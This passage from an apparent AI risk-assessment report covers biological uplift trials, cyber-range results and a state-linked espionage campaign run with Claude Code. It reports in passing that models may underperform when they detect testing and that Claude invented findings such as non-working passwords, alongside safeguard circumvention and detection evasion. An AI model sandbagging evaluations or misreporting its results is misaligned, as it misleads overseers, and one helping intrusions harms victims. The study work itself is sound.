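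Attackers make a flaw in an argument about safeguards more dangerous because they look for it and may use it. By contrast, a mistake in the theory of solar flares doesn't make a flare more likely. A new AI model can also make an old argument false. For example, if the developer had argued that amateurs couldn't follow the technical instructions, the reviewer should raise the estimated chance of a flaw when a model becomes better at teaching beginners. The reviewer should do the same when the argument relies on a test that turns out to be easier or harder than a real attack.

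A second argument helps if it can't fail for the same reasons as the first. Two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of a serious flaw, would both be flawed only once in 10,000 cases. But if both rely on the same test of the AI model, one bad test could invalidate both.

### Margins, layers and monitoring

Drouin and colleagues say in NUREG-1855 that no analysis can address a way of failing that nobody knows about. Instead of asking operators to calculate the risk from unknown conditions, they rely on safety margins, defence in depth (several layers of protection) and monitoring of the plant's performance, which can work against a problem that nobody has identified. For example, a wall built two metres higher than the worst expected flood will hold back some floods that the engineers failed to predict, whatever caused them.

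The required evidence also depends on how close the calculated risk is to the acceptable limit. If the result is a tenth of the limit or less, the Commission's staff ask for relatively little justification. As it gets closer to the limit, they examine the uncertainties and the findings of earlier reviewers in more detail. For a result near the limit, they expect the operator to take extra protective measures and would probably audit the model. If the result clearly exceeds the limit, they would usually reject the proposal unless it reduces the plant's overall risk.

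A tenfold margin gives enough protection if the omitted conditions add less than nine times the calculated risk. Nobody can verify that directly, and the Shuttle's history is a reason for caution. If a model included only 5% of the true risk, the true risk would be 20 times the calculated figure, and a tenfold margin would be too small. Engineers can at least compare a margin with past surprises and increase it for designs with little operating history.

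Layers of protection have a similar weakness. If each of two safeguards fails in one attack out of 100, and they fail independently, both will fail in one out of 10,000. But if another one in 1,000 attacks defeats both by exploiting something they share, such as the same underlying AI model, both will fail in about 11 out of 10,000. Adding a third safeguard built on that model would barely help, but one that works differently, such as a human check before the system sends money, might help a great deal.

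Developers that sign the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI commit to defining in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, and to including a safety margin when they judge whether a model meets that standard. The margin must allow for changes in the sources of risk, such as abilities that improve after the assessment. It must also allow for weaknesses in the assessment, such as testers failing to draw out everything the model can do, and for people bypassing safeguards. The Code mentions the accuracy of similar past assessments as something to consider, which would give developers a reason to record how often their earlier judgements were wrong.

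The Code doesn't say how large the margin should be. Suppose a developer decides that the risk is unacceptable once a model can complete 60% of the tasks in a cyber test. From past experience, it expects that a more determined tester could raise the score by 10 points, and that new tools could add another 15 before the next assessment. It should then use a margin of 25 points and strengthen its safeguards when the measured score reaches 35%. Another developer could choose 5 points and also claim to have included a margin, so an outsider would need to see the reasons for each figure.

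A margin on a test score protects only against dangers that depend on the tested ability. It would not help if staff relied too heavily on AI, which is the route to harm that reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case described. Wisakanto and colleagues' advice to leave an ample margin for unforeseeable risks has the same problem, because the assessor has to decide what to measure the margin in. For dangers that no test covers, a developer has to depend more on layers of protection and on noticing problems early.

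The Code therefore also asks developers to monitor their models after release and to report serious incidents. Monitoring is most useful when the developer can still act on the findings. A company that runs a model on its own computers can restrict it within hours of discovering a new kind of misuse. A company that has published its model for download can't recall the copies, so it needs a larger safety margin before release.

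## Testing biological plans with expert review and laboratory trials

Nobody can run repeated trials of a biological attack, so a threat model of one can't be tested from beginning to end. Researchers have tested parts of such models by asking AI systems questions about laboratory biology, having experts score attack plans that people wrote with AI help, and watching beginners attempt harmless laboratory tasks. Each of these methods comes closer to a real attack than the one before it, costs more, and exposes failure conditions that the earlier ones miss.

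| Evidence | Failure conditions it can reveal | Failure conditions it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge questions | The AI system gives wrong or incomplete answers | The user asks the wrong questions or can't recognise a bad answer |
| Written plans scored by experts | The plan contains an error, skips a step or needs resources the attackers lack | The attackers can't carry out the plan |
| Laboratory trials on harmless tasks | Users choose the wrong materials, handle them badly, follow bad advice or run out of time | Suppliers refuse an order, the police notice, or the separate parts don't work together |
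| A complete attack | All of them | None, but nobody can run this test |

### Knowledge questions

The Virology Capabilities Test covers practical problems in laboratory work, often with images. In its hardest form, a model must select every correct statement and no incorrect ones. Experts average 22.1% on it. According to Anthropic's system card, a report on the model's abilities and risks, Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, scored 48.3%. Anthropic's testers reported that Claude went from below expert level to comfortably above it within a year.

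An analyst can no longer assume that attackers would be unable to get answers to their technical questions. But the test gives the model well-formed questions, and a beginner may not know what to ask.

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested novices on eight sets of computer-based biology tasks, with or without AI. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). They also beat experts who had only the internet on three of the four sets with expert scores. Yet AI systems working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best from the models. With practice, users could get better results from the same models.

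Instructions for laboratory work are harder to mark than multiple-choice answers. In *Automated Grading for Efficiently Evaluating the Dual-Use Biological Capabilities*, Persaud, Lee and colleagues (2025) used an AI system to mark them. They found that a language model could give relevant instructions for common procedures, but they wanted a more rigorous study of the AI marker's accuracy before drawing firm conclusions.

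### RAND's study of written plans

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks*, a study by Mouton, Lucas and Guest (2024) for the research organisation RAND, tested whole attack plans written with and without language models from the summer of 2023. Twelve teams of three researchers played the attackers in four invented scenarios. In each scenario, one team had only the internet, and two teams each also had a different language model. Each team had seven weeks to write a plan, with at most 80 hours of work per person.

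Four experts in biology and four in security scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (no discernible flaws). They discussed their disagreements before giving final scores. Mouton and colleagues then combined the two kinds of score:

viability = √(biological score × operational score)

One plan scored 4.50 for its operations but only 1.25 for its biology, so its viability score was 2.37. An ordinary average would have given it 2.88. The formula gives less credit for a strong half when the other is weak, because an attack needs both halves to work.

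Plans written with AI scored 3.30 on average, and plans written without it scored 3.52. A difference this large could easily arise by chance (p = 0.64). No plan reached the satisfactory range, which starts at 7. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning a biological attack.

With only twelve teams, the study could not detect a modest effect. Its published figures imply a 95% confidence interval for the effect of AI from about 1.2 points worse to 0.8 points better. Even a 0.8-point improvement would have left the average plan well short of satisfactory, so the evidence that these teams did not produce good plans is stronger than the evidence that AI made no difference.

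Who was on a team seemed to matter more than whether it had access to AI. Mouton and colleagues added two teams with operational experience but little knowledge of biology or language models, and these teams' plans scored 2.12 and 1.25. Another added team, skilled at getting around a model's safeguards, scored 5.24, the highest of all fifteen. The researchers attribute this team's biological score mainly to careful reading of published research. Only four experts scored its plan, and they skipped the formal discussion that lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

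One of the models in the study also refused many detailed questions, which sent its users back to search engines. A null result could therefore mean either that the model lacked useful knowledge or that its safeguards withheld it, and an attacker with an unprotected model would not face those safeguards. Walsh (2024) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that neither this experiment nor another from the same period was conclusive, and that both were more useful as guides to future research.

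### Anthropic's trials with experts

As of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) listed a trial for only one of seven AI developers, Anthropic. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a weapon. The control group used basic internet resources, and the other group also had a version of Claude without safeguards.

Anthropic has repeated a more specialised trial with successive models. Experts with PhD-level training write a step-by-step procedure for a difficult virology task, with or without Claude, and graders score it using a marking scheme from the consulting firm Deloitte. The graders also count critical failures, up to a maximum of 18 per procedure. The results below come from Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 4.5 (2025) and its later card for Opus 4.6.

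| Model | Mean score with AI | Ratio to control group | Critical failures with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 0.403 | 1.32 | 9.57 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 0.498 | 1.82 | 8.36 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.668 | 1.97 | 5.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.52 | Not given | 6.6 |

The raw scores are hard to compare because participants had two days in the Opus 4 trial and four in the Opus 4.5 trial. Dividing each score with AI by its ratio gives control group scores of about 0.27 and 0.34, which suggests that the extra time helped people without AI too. The score with AI rose by 34% between the two trials, but the ratio rose by only 8%.

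The Opus 4.6 group had three days and did worse than the Opus 4.5 group. The later card gives slightly different figures for Opus 4.5 (0.61 and 5.6 critical failures), but the Opus 4.6 group did worse by either set. Anterola and colleagues warn that both the near-doubling and the reversal may be indistinguishable from noise, because the trials were small and Anthropic published no confidence intervals. They add that a model may perform worse if it detects that it is in a trial.

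Before testing Opus 4.5, Anthropic registered two thresholds, either of which it would treat as an important sign of growing ability: a mean score more than twice the control group's, or an average of fewer than 4.5 critical failures. Opus 4.5 narrowly missed the first and clearly missed the second. For Opus 4.6, Anthropic lowered the critical failure threshold to 1.8, which it considers more representative of the problems people face when carrying out a complex procedure in the laboratory.

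A rough calculation supports that reasoning. Anthropic notes that a single critical failure would probably ruin a procedure. If all 18 possible failures were independent and equally likely, an average of 4.5 would leave about one procedure in 180 without any:

(1 − 4.5/18)¹⁸ = 0.75¹⁸ ≈ 0.006

An average of 1.8 failures per procedure would leave about 15% of procedures with none. If the failures cluster in the work of weaker participants, as seems likely, more procedures would have none at either average.

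The change also makes a warning less likely. According to *Section 2*, an unofficial online summary of Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, participants using that model averaged 4.3 critical failures. If that figure is correct, the result would have crossed the original limit but not the new one. The summary also reports that nobody produced a complete procedure, which suggests the original limit would have triggered a warning before anyone had a workable plan. Some developers might want a warning that early because they need time to prepare safeguards.

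In an Anthropic trial, twenty molecular biologists with PhDs had up to 20 hours over three days to write reports on new kinds of laboratory work. Those with Claude scored about twice as high as those without it, but the graders did not broadly agree that any single plan was highly creative or likely to succeed. The summary of the Mythos Preview card describes a similar result in a trial of catastrophic scenarios. *CB Threat Models*, another page of that summary, reports that the model tended to favor complicated designs over practical ones and was poor at telling feasible plans from infeasible ones.

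A plan can score higher and still fail because a marking scheme gives partial credit, while a laboratory trial usually succeeds only if every essential part is correct. If a plan has 18 essential parts and AI help raises the number of correct ones from six to twelve, the score doubles but the plan still fails. An analyst who multiplied an attacker's chance of success by 1.97 would be wrongly assuming that it rises in proportion to the score.

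A low chance of success in these trials doesn't make the models safe to release without safeguards. Anthropic writes in *Claude Mythos 5.2*, a later product announcement, that models as capable as Mythos Preview have biological abilities that people could misuse to create dangerous weapons.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

A flawless written procedure can still fail if the person following it contaminates a sample or picks up the wrong bottle. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) looked for such problems in the largest public trial of its kind, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, with no more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to have access to both AI and the internet, and the other 76 to have only the internet.

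The participants worked alone in a fully equipped laboratory for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks in the summer of 2025. They had five harmless tasks that together represented the work of making a virus. The first was an exercise in measuring liquids, and the last was a measurement. The three core tasks in between were growing cells, assembling genetic material and producing a harmless virus. The researchers gave the participants goals but no instructions, and they had to choose their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

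Everyone received four hours of training in using AI before the researchers assigned the groups. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally block dangerous requests. The people who judged the results did not know which group a sample came from. Hong and colleagues registered the main outcome, completion of all three core tasks, before the participants began.

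Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2%) completed the core tasks, compared with five of the 76 people in the internet group (6.6%), who worked without AI. The ratio of the two completion rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62. The groups did not differ by a statistically significant amount on any individual task either. Growing cells came closest to significance, with 68.8% of the AI group and 55.3% of the internet group succeeding (p = 0.059).

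Among the 128 people who attended at least 35 sessions or finished everything early, the gap in that task was larger (79.7% versus 62.5%) and statistically significant. This is weaker evidence than the main comparison because people dropped out after the random assignment, so those who remained in the two groups may have differed in ways that affected their success.

The AI group did make more progress towards completion. Hong and colleagues divided the four tasks after the measuring exercise into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them. The AI group also grew cells successfully about six days earlier on average. After seeing how few people had finished, the researchers combined the results from all five tasks in a statistical model that allowed for differences in skill and difficulty. They estimated that AI would multiply the chance of completing a typical task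 by 1.42, with a 95% interval of 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5% probability that the true effect was positive.

The participants' records show several ways good answers can fail to produce good laboratory work. The AI group asked for materials sooner than the internet group, but its first requests were no more likely to be correct. The models often recommended the wrong materials or produced incorrect sequences for the genetic assembly task. People who used AI more were not detectably more successful at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any individual AI model, perhaps because a video can show a beginner what a healthy sample looks like.

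### What the null result can exclude

So few people finished that three more completions in the AI group would have reversed the result, raising the ratio from 0.79 to 1.38. The confidence interval includes both a large benefit and a large disadvantage from AI. If the internet group's true completion rate was 6.6%, a ratio of 2.62 would mean that about 17% of people with AI could finish.

Hong and colleagues had expected many more people to succeed. They sized the trial assuming that 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. In a separate survey, experts and experienced forecasters predicted 12% and 27%.

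The results rule out the 27% forecast for the AI group, because four successes among 77 people give a 95% upper confidence limit of about 13%. They don't rule out the predicted relative benefit of AI, because a rise from 12% to 27% is a ratio of 2.25, which lies inside the interval. The forecasters clearly underestimated the obstacles facing a novice with AI, but it's unclear whether they also overestimated how much AI helps.

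Hong and colleagues calculated that, at the completion rate they observed, a trial of this size would have a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. A finding of "no significant difference" is therefore a poor reason to assume zero uplift in a threat model.

The combined estimate is more informative because many more people completed individual tasks than the whole sequence. It suggests that an average improvement of more than 2.62 times per task is unlikely. (The same number appears in both intervals by coincidence.) But the researchers designed this analysis after seeing the results, and it assumes that success on one task is informative about the others.

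An analyst also shouldn't apply 1.42 to every step of a plan. Doing so for three core tasks would give

1.42³ ≈ 2.9

The same statistical model estimated 1.32 for completing all three tasks, with an interval of 0.69 to 2.35. The 1.42 estimate is for a hypothetical typical task, and the three real tasks shared participants and varied in difficulty.

The trial was easier than an attack in some ways and harder in others. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, and participants did not have to work in secret or combine the tasks into one project. But they worked alone, could not study at home and stopped after eight weeks, while an attacker might have colleagues and several years. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as an estimate of the worst case.

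The models have also changed since 2025, and no comparable public trial with 2026 models appears to exist yet. Zhang and colleagues found a fourfold improvement on computer-based tasks, but this can't substitute for such a trial because their participants never had to handle a sample.

### The dispute over hands-on skill

Threat models can easily omit what biologists often call tacit knowledge, skill that people gain through practice and find hard to put into words. A written plan may include a step for growing cells but not the experience needed to notice that they are dying. Experts who grade the plan may mark that step as correct because they could do it themselves.

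The standard historical example is Aum Shinrikyo, the Japanese cult that killed people on the Tokyo subway in 1995 with a chemical weapon. It had money and members with scientific training, but its earlier attempts to use biological weapons failed. People who think hands-on skill is a major obstacle see this as evidence that money and scientific training are not enough.

The example is ambiguous because a failed attack doesn't show which obstacle stopped it. Mouton and colleagues blame the cult's poor understanding of the organism it was using, and a language model might be able to supply some of that missing knowledge. But if the cult failed mainly because its members made mistakes in the laboratory, advice from a model might have helped much less.

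Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, argue that safety assessments rely too heavily on the need for tacit knowledge as a barrier to weapons development. They point to a Norwegian ultranationalist who carried out complex chemical syntheses to build a bomb, and to past efforts to document how to produce viruses. They use these cases to identify the elements of a successful technical project that a model can describe in words. They report that all three 2024 models they questioned gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus. They conclude that such models could already guide a motivated person in developing a biological weapon.

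Brent and McKelvey's cases show that some difficult technical work is possible without an apprenticeship. But the bomb maker worked in chemistry, where he did not have to keep anything alive. They also chose him because he succeeded, just as their opponents choose Aum Shinrikyo because it failed, so neither example shows how often people with similar resources succeed. The conversations with the models are evidence about the quality of the instructions, but a novice would still have to carry those instructions out.

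The trial by Hong and colleagues gives each side some support. Very few novices finished the core tasks, even with AI models that scored well on biology tests. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because it depends on sterile technique and judging cells by eye, but more than half of the novices without AI taught themselves to do it. Participants had more trouble assembling genetic material, a task on which the models gave many wrong answers. Part of what looks like a lack of hands-on skill may therefore be a lack of reliable information, which better models could provide.

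Anthropic reports in its Opus 4.6 card that the experts it surveyed generally consider tacit knowledge important, though some think its importance as a barrier may be overstated. The company is still unsure about the balance between theory and practical skill and has funded longer studies of the question.

Automation may weaken the barrier whichever side is right about the past. Anterola and colleagues describe an AI tool that designs gene-editing experiments for people without specialist training, and systems that combine AI with smart glasses and robots to assist people in the laboratory. In another project, AI systems designed 92 small antibody-like proteins that researchers then validated in experiments. Lee, Worland and colleagues (2026) found in *Can LLM Agents Select and Engage with Biological Tools?* that AI agents can begin to use specialised biological software, which could reduce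 the expertise needed for design work.

None of this work demonstrates a complete attack, as Anterola and colleagues acknowledge. They argue that physical and practical barriers still limit attackers but are eroding, so a threat model that relies on them needs regular review. The effect on an estimate can be large. Suppose an attacker has a 0.2 chance of getting the knowledge right and, after that, a 0.05 chance of completing the physical work:

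0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01

If AI raises the first figure to 0.9, the total rises to 0.045, which is 4.5 times as high as before but still low because of the practical barrier. If automation then raises the second figure to 0.2, the total reaches 0.18. An analyst who ignored the practical barrier would have estimated 0.9 from the start, while one who assumed it was permanent would still estimate 0.045 after automation had weakened it.

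### Why nobody can check the full model

After these tests, an analyst still has to use the combined evidence to estimate the chance that a real attack succeeds. For many kinds of cyber attack, the analyst could compare that estimate with records of past cases. But the Global Terrorism Database, which Mouton and colleagues used, lists only 36 biological attacks among 209,706 terrorist attacks over about 50 years. Those 36 attacks killed about nine people in total, far fewer than in the catastrophes that most biological threat models describe.

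Anterola and colleagues put the rate of successful, sophisticated biological attacks in modern times at effectively zero. They explain that an analyst can't observe any of the three quantities that determine the risk: how often capable groups try, how often they succeed, and how many people a successful attack would kill. They therefore describe the probabilities in a model of this risk as structured expert judgements and don't propose a numerical threshold for it. Consulting more experts could make the judgements more consistent, but nobody could check them against outcomes.

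An absence of successful attacks can fit very different explanations. Suppose one analyst thinks a capable group attempts an attack once every ten years with a 10% chance of success, and another thinks such a group makes an attempt every year with a 1% chance. Both expect one success per century and put the chance of seeing none in 50 years at about 60%, so 50 years without a successful attack wouldn't favour either view.

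The choice between these explanations matters once AI changes the chance of success. If AI raised it to 20% for every group, the first analyst would expect a successful attack every 50 years and the second would expect one every five. Choosing between them requires knowing how many groups have tried and failed, but groups that fail in secret rarely leave a record.

Waiting for more data would not help quickly either. If AI tripled the yearly chance of a successful attack from 1% to 3%, the chance of ten years without one would still be about 74%, compared with about 90% if AI had changed nothing.

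## Testing cyber attack models on practice networks and against real incidents

Researchers can rehearse a complete cyber attack, unlike a biological one, by letting an AI system attack a simulated company as often as they can afford. They can also compare cyber threat models with real intrusions and with estimates of yearly damage. Each of these tests has gaps, some of which make attacks look easier than they are and others harder.

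### Results from "The Last Ones"

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, built a practice network, or cyber range, called "The Last Ones". The simulated attack takes 32 steps, from exploring a company's network to taking it over completely, and AISI estimates that a person would need 20 hours. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, which AISI published in April 2026, reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the attack, and did so in 3 of its 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 and never completed the attack.

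A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported that a newer version of Mythos Preview completed the first range in 6 of 10 attempts, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 did so in 3 of 10. The newer Mythos Preview also completed a second range, "Cooling Tower", in 3 of 10 attempts. No model had previously completed this range, which simulates an attack on industrial equipment. The earlier version of Mythos Preview had got stuck among the ordinary office computers, so its failure gave little information about whether it could attack the industrial controls.

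Published figures for GPT-5.5 differ. OpenAI's system card reports 1 completion in 10 from AISI's tests before release. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) gives 2 in 10, the same figure AISI had announced on 30 April. AISI's May post gives 3 in 10 without explaining the change.

| Model | When reported (2026) | Completions | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | April | 0 in 10 | 0% to 31% |
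| Claude Mythos Preview, first version | April | 3 in 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer version | May | 6 in 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, before release | April | 1 in 10 | 0.3% to 45% |
| GPT-5.5 | 30 April | 2 in 10 | 3% to 56% |
| GPT-5.5 | May | 3 in 10 | 7% to 65% |

The intervals are wide because luck has a large effect on ten attempts. To find the limits for three completions, an analyst looks for the success rates at which that result would be surprising. If the true rate p were 0.067, the chance of three or more completions would be

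1 − [(1 − p)¹⁰ + 10p(1 − p)⁹ + 45p²(1 − p)⁸] ≈ 0.025

If p were 0.65, the chance of three or fewer would also be about 0.025. Any rate between these two is reasonably compatible with the result. All three figures for GPT-5.5 could easily come from the same true rate.

Even Mythos Preview's improvement from three completions to six could be luck. If both versions had a true rate of 45%, two sets of ten attempts would differ by at least three completions about a quarter of the time. The newer version's success on Cooling Tower makes a real improvement more likely. Anterola and colleagues based their harm totals on the figure of 0.60, and within the interval of 26% to 88%, those totals could fall by more than half or rise by almost half.

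The ten runs averaged 22 steps, or 220 in total. The three successful runs account for 96 of these, so the seven failed runs averaged about 18 steps. If every step had been equally hard and three in ten runs had still succeeded, the failed runs would have averaged only about 12. The later steps therefore seem to be harder, or the agents ran out of budget before they could finish. AISI limited each run to 100 million tokens (the small pieces of text that a model reads and writes) and found that performance was still improving at that limit, so an attacker who used more tokens might do better.

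It is also hard to tell why a run stopped. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from July 2026, notes that an agent may stall because it lacks the hacking skill for a step or because it can't keep following a long plan. An analyst who wrongly blamed a lack of skill might expect a few hours of human help to solve the problem, but the agent would soon lose track of its plan again.

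### Obstacles the range leaves out

AISI lists several ways in which its ranges are easier than many real networks. They have no active defenders or defensive software, and agents aren't penalized for actions that would set off an alert. The agents also start with access to the network. AISI concludes that Mythos Preview can attack at least small, weakly defended companies once it has access to their networks, but can't say whether it could attack well-defended ones.

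In April 2026, AISI was planning to build ranges with monitoring and defenders who respond in real time. It was still developing active defences in May, and in July it reported that its ranges lacked defenders, defensive tools and penalties for triggering alerts. AISI's blog had not announced results from a defended range by October.

Even a small chance of detection at each step could make a large difference. Suppose defenders have a 5% chance of noticing and stopping the agent at each of the 32 steps, and the agent would otherwise finish 60% of the time. Its chance of finishing becomes

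0.6 × 0.95³² ≈ 0.12

The result is 0.43 with a 1% chance of detection per step and 0.02 with a 10% chance. An analyst can't find the right percentage by counting the actions in AISI's recorded runs that would have raised an alarm, because an agent that isn't penalized for alerts has no reason to avoid them and might act more cautiously on a defended network.

Other tests give some idea of how well models avoid detection. In tests by the security company Irregular, reported in OpenAI's system card, GPT-5.5 succeeded 98% of the time on simulated network attacks but only 54% of the time on evasion tasks. Irregular considered the model's weakness at keeping an operation hidden one of the limits on its usefulness in real attacks. OpenAI's own practice networks include one that temporarily locks out an agent that sets off too many defences at once. GPT-5.5 passed that test, and the two previous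 models failed. But a temporary lockout is a milder penalty than having a security team investigate the alert and disconnect the machine.

Defensive software doesn't always detect an agent either. In July 2026, AISI used AI agents to look for weaknesses in a copy of its own research platform with the same defences as the original. One basic commercial alerting system flagged none of the agents' activity. A threat model that assumes every company with alerting software would notice an attack could therefore overestimate how hard the attack is.

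In the RAND report *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026) argue that realistic tests now probably need active defenders. They add that such tests are much more complex and expensive, and that the results depend on the defenders' skill. If an agent beat one team and lost to another, an analyst would have to decide which team was more like the staff of an ordinary hospital.

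Defenders can also make retrying less useful. AISI estimates that a full run costs about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a model that anyone can download. On an unwatched network, an attacker with a 30% chance of success per attempt would have an 83% chance of succeeding at least once in five independent attempts. If the first failure alerted defenders who then shut the attacker out, the chance would stay at 30%. Tests on an undefended range therefore omit defenders' ability both to hinder each attempt and to prevent later ones.

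### Networks with a route already in place

Anyone who builds a range also has to give the agent a way to succeed. The Last Ones contains common weaknesses, such as unpatched software and reused passwords, arranged so that an attacker can get from one end of the network to the other. A real company may have several of these weaknesses without their forming a complete path. If 40% of companies had a complete path and an agent could follow such a path 60% of the time, the agent would succeed against 24% of companies.

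AISI had only two ranges in May, and The Last Ones has only about 20 machines. *RangeFactory* (2026) describes a system that automatically builds practice networks in larger numbers by linking environments that each contain one vulnerability. Its test set has 1,148 networks based on 287 attack chains. On these networks, agents were much better at the early stages of an attack than at extending it through several machines. This is good evidence that the difficulty of long attacks isn't specific to AISI's network. But the system accepts a network only after carrying out its attack from start to finish, so all 1,148 have a route that works.

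Irregular's newer test, FrontierCyber, gives a model an objective to achieve against current commercial software or hardware, and the testers don't plant a vulnerability or choose a path in advance. According to Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra succeeded on 63% of the easy tasks and 30% of the medium tasks, compared with 14% and 15% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. An analyst whose threat model assumed that finding an unplanted flaw would remain an obstacle would have had to revise it after one new release.

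These tests still don't measure how often criminals would succeed. *When AI leaves the lab*, a UK government article from June 2026, warns that evaluation in synthetic environments gives a limited understanding of real-world use. Real attacks depend partly on a company's value to the attacker, the attacker's patience and the chance of arrest, and no practice network includes these factors.

### From benchmark scores to step probabilities

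The nine cyber attack models by Murray and colleagues need a probability for every step of an attack, including steps that no one has tested on a practice network. To estimate how AI changes these probabilities, the researchers use two benchmarks, or standard sets of test problems. Cybench has 40 hacking puzzles, which they rank by how long the fastest human team took to solve each one. BountyBench has 40 real vulnerabilities from programmes that pay people to report flaws, and an AI model must find, exploit or repair them.

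The researchers generally use Cybench for steps that require cryptography or inventive use of tools, and BountyBench for steps that involve exploiting flaws in working systems. BountyBench has no reliable measure of difficulty, so the researchers had language models rank its tasks in four ways and combined the rankings. A cybersecurity expert then ranked some of the tasks as a check.

Here is an invented example of how a score becomes a probability. Experts estimate that a ransomware gang without AI has a 50% chance of running its code on the victim's machine. They raise this to 60% if the gang has a model that can reliably solve a one-hour puzzle, and to 70% if the model can solve an eight-hour puzzle. When a new model solves the eight-hour puzzle, the researchers replace 50% with 70% and recalculate the attack's overall chance of success. For the network takeover, this change alone would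 raise that chance from 0.084 to about 0.12.

The researchers have usually not observed a gang using the new AI system, so they rely on expert judgement to link benchmark puzzles to real crimes. This link is especially weak for steps that involve deceiving people, because neither benchmark tests deception. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that they have to extrapolate to these steps from hacking problems. As a result, the estimate for deceptive emails could rise because a model got better at cryptography.

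AISI's results show another problem with using separate puzzles to predict how a model will perform in a long attack. With no tight limit on tokens, GPT-5.5 solved all six of the longest tasks in AISI's set of isolated hacking problems, each of which would take an expert at least eight hours, but it completed The Last Ones in only three of ten attempts. Once models solve every task on a benchmark, the score also no longer distinguishes between them, so a risk model based on that score would give two systems the same estimate even if one was much better at completing whole attacks.

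The starting probabilities are also uncertain. Murray and colleagues want them to describe attacks without useful AI, but mostly take them from records of the previous two or three years. If AI was already helping criminals significantly in that period, the records include some of its effect, and adding uplift would count that effect twice. The researchers argue that the models were too weak for this to matter much. In May 2024, for example, OpenAI's GPT-4o solved only 12.5% of Cybench.

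The AI systems available in 2025 raised the estimated risk in seven of the nine scenarios, and a future system that could reliably solve every benchmark task raised it significantly further. The increase came from more attackers, more attempts, a greater chance of success and more damage per attack, and no single factor dominated across the scenarios. AI helped most with gaining entry, running malicious code and causing the final damage. The researchers found that neither amateurs nor skilled attackers consistently gained more from AI. They advise against using the exact numbers to make decisions.

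The experts disagreed much more about the number of attackers, the number of attempts and the damage than about the chances of success. Cyber ranges can't settle those disagreements, because they test only what happens once someone has decided to attack. More runs of The Last Ones, for example, would make only the estimated chances of success more certain.

### What happens to partial success

In Murray and colleagues' models, every step either succeeds or fails, and one failure ends the attack. This keeps the calculation manageable, but real attackers often get part of what they want. A gang might copy half of a hospital's patient records before someone disconnects the server, which may be enough to demand a ransom.

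Suppose that 50% of attempts get all the records and cause $1 million of damage, 30% get half of them and cause $400,000, and 20% get nothing. The average damage is

(0.5 × $1,000,000) + (0.3 × $400,000) = $620,000

The average falls to $500,000 if the analyst counts partial thefts as failures, and rises to $800,000 if the analyst counts them as successes that each cause the full $1 million in losses. Experts who interpret "success" differently could therefore disagree about the probability of success even if they agree about what usually happens.

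Repeated steps cause a similar difficulty. An attacker may have to move between machines many times, and Murray and colleagues ask for one probability that covers all of those moves. The later moves may be easier than the first, because the attacker can use the same method again. If each of five moves had an independent 80% chance of success, all five would succeed 33% of the time. If the later moves were certain to succeed once the first had, the figure would be 80%. The expert has to account for how the moves depend on each other when choosing the single number, and the model doesn't record which assumption the expert made.

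Counting only complete attacks on a practice network loses information about partial progress. Claude Opus 4.6 never finished The Last Ones, a 32-step range, so a threat model based only on completion rate would put its chance of success at zero. But Opus 4.6 completed 16 steps on average, which might be enough for an attacker who wanted a few passwords to sell rather than control of the whole network. Reporting a separate success rate for each attacker goal would make such results more useful.

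### The GTG-1002 campaign

In November 2025, Anthropic published *Disrupting the First Reported AI-Orchestrated Cyber Espionage Campaign*, which describes a campaign that year by a group that Anthropic calls GTG-1002 and believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, to attack about 30 organisations, and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work, while people made a few important decisions in each attack.

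Claude often overstated its findings and occasionally invented them. It claimed to have obtained passwords that didn't work, and presented public information as an important discovery. The attackers therefore had to check its results, which Anthropic considers an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks.

An analyst could represent this obstacle as a lower chance of success, as more time spent on each attack, or as both. If the attackers fail to notice a false result, the next step may fail. If they check everything, their chance of success may hardly change, but each attack takes more of their time. A group that spends a third of its working hours checking can make fewer attempts each year, and a model that adjusted only the step probabilities would leave out that effect.

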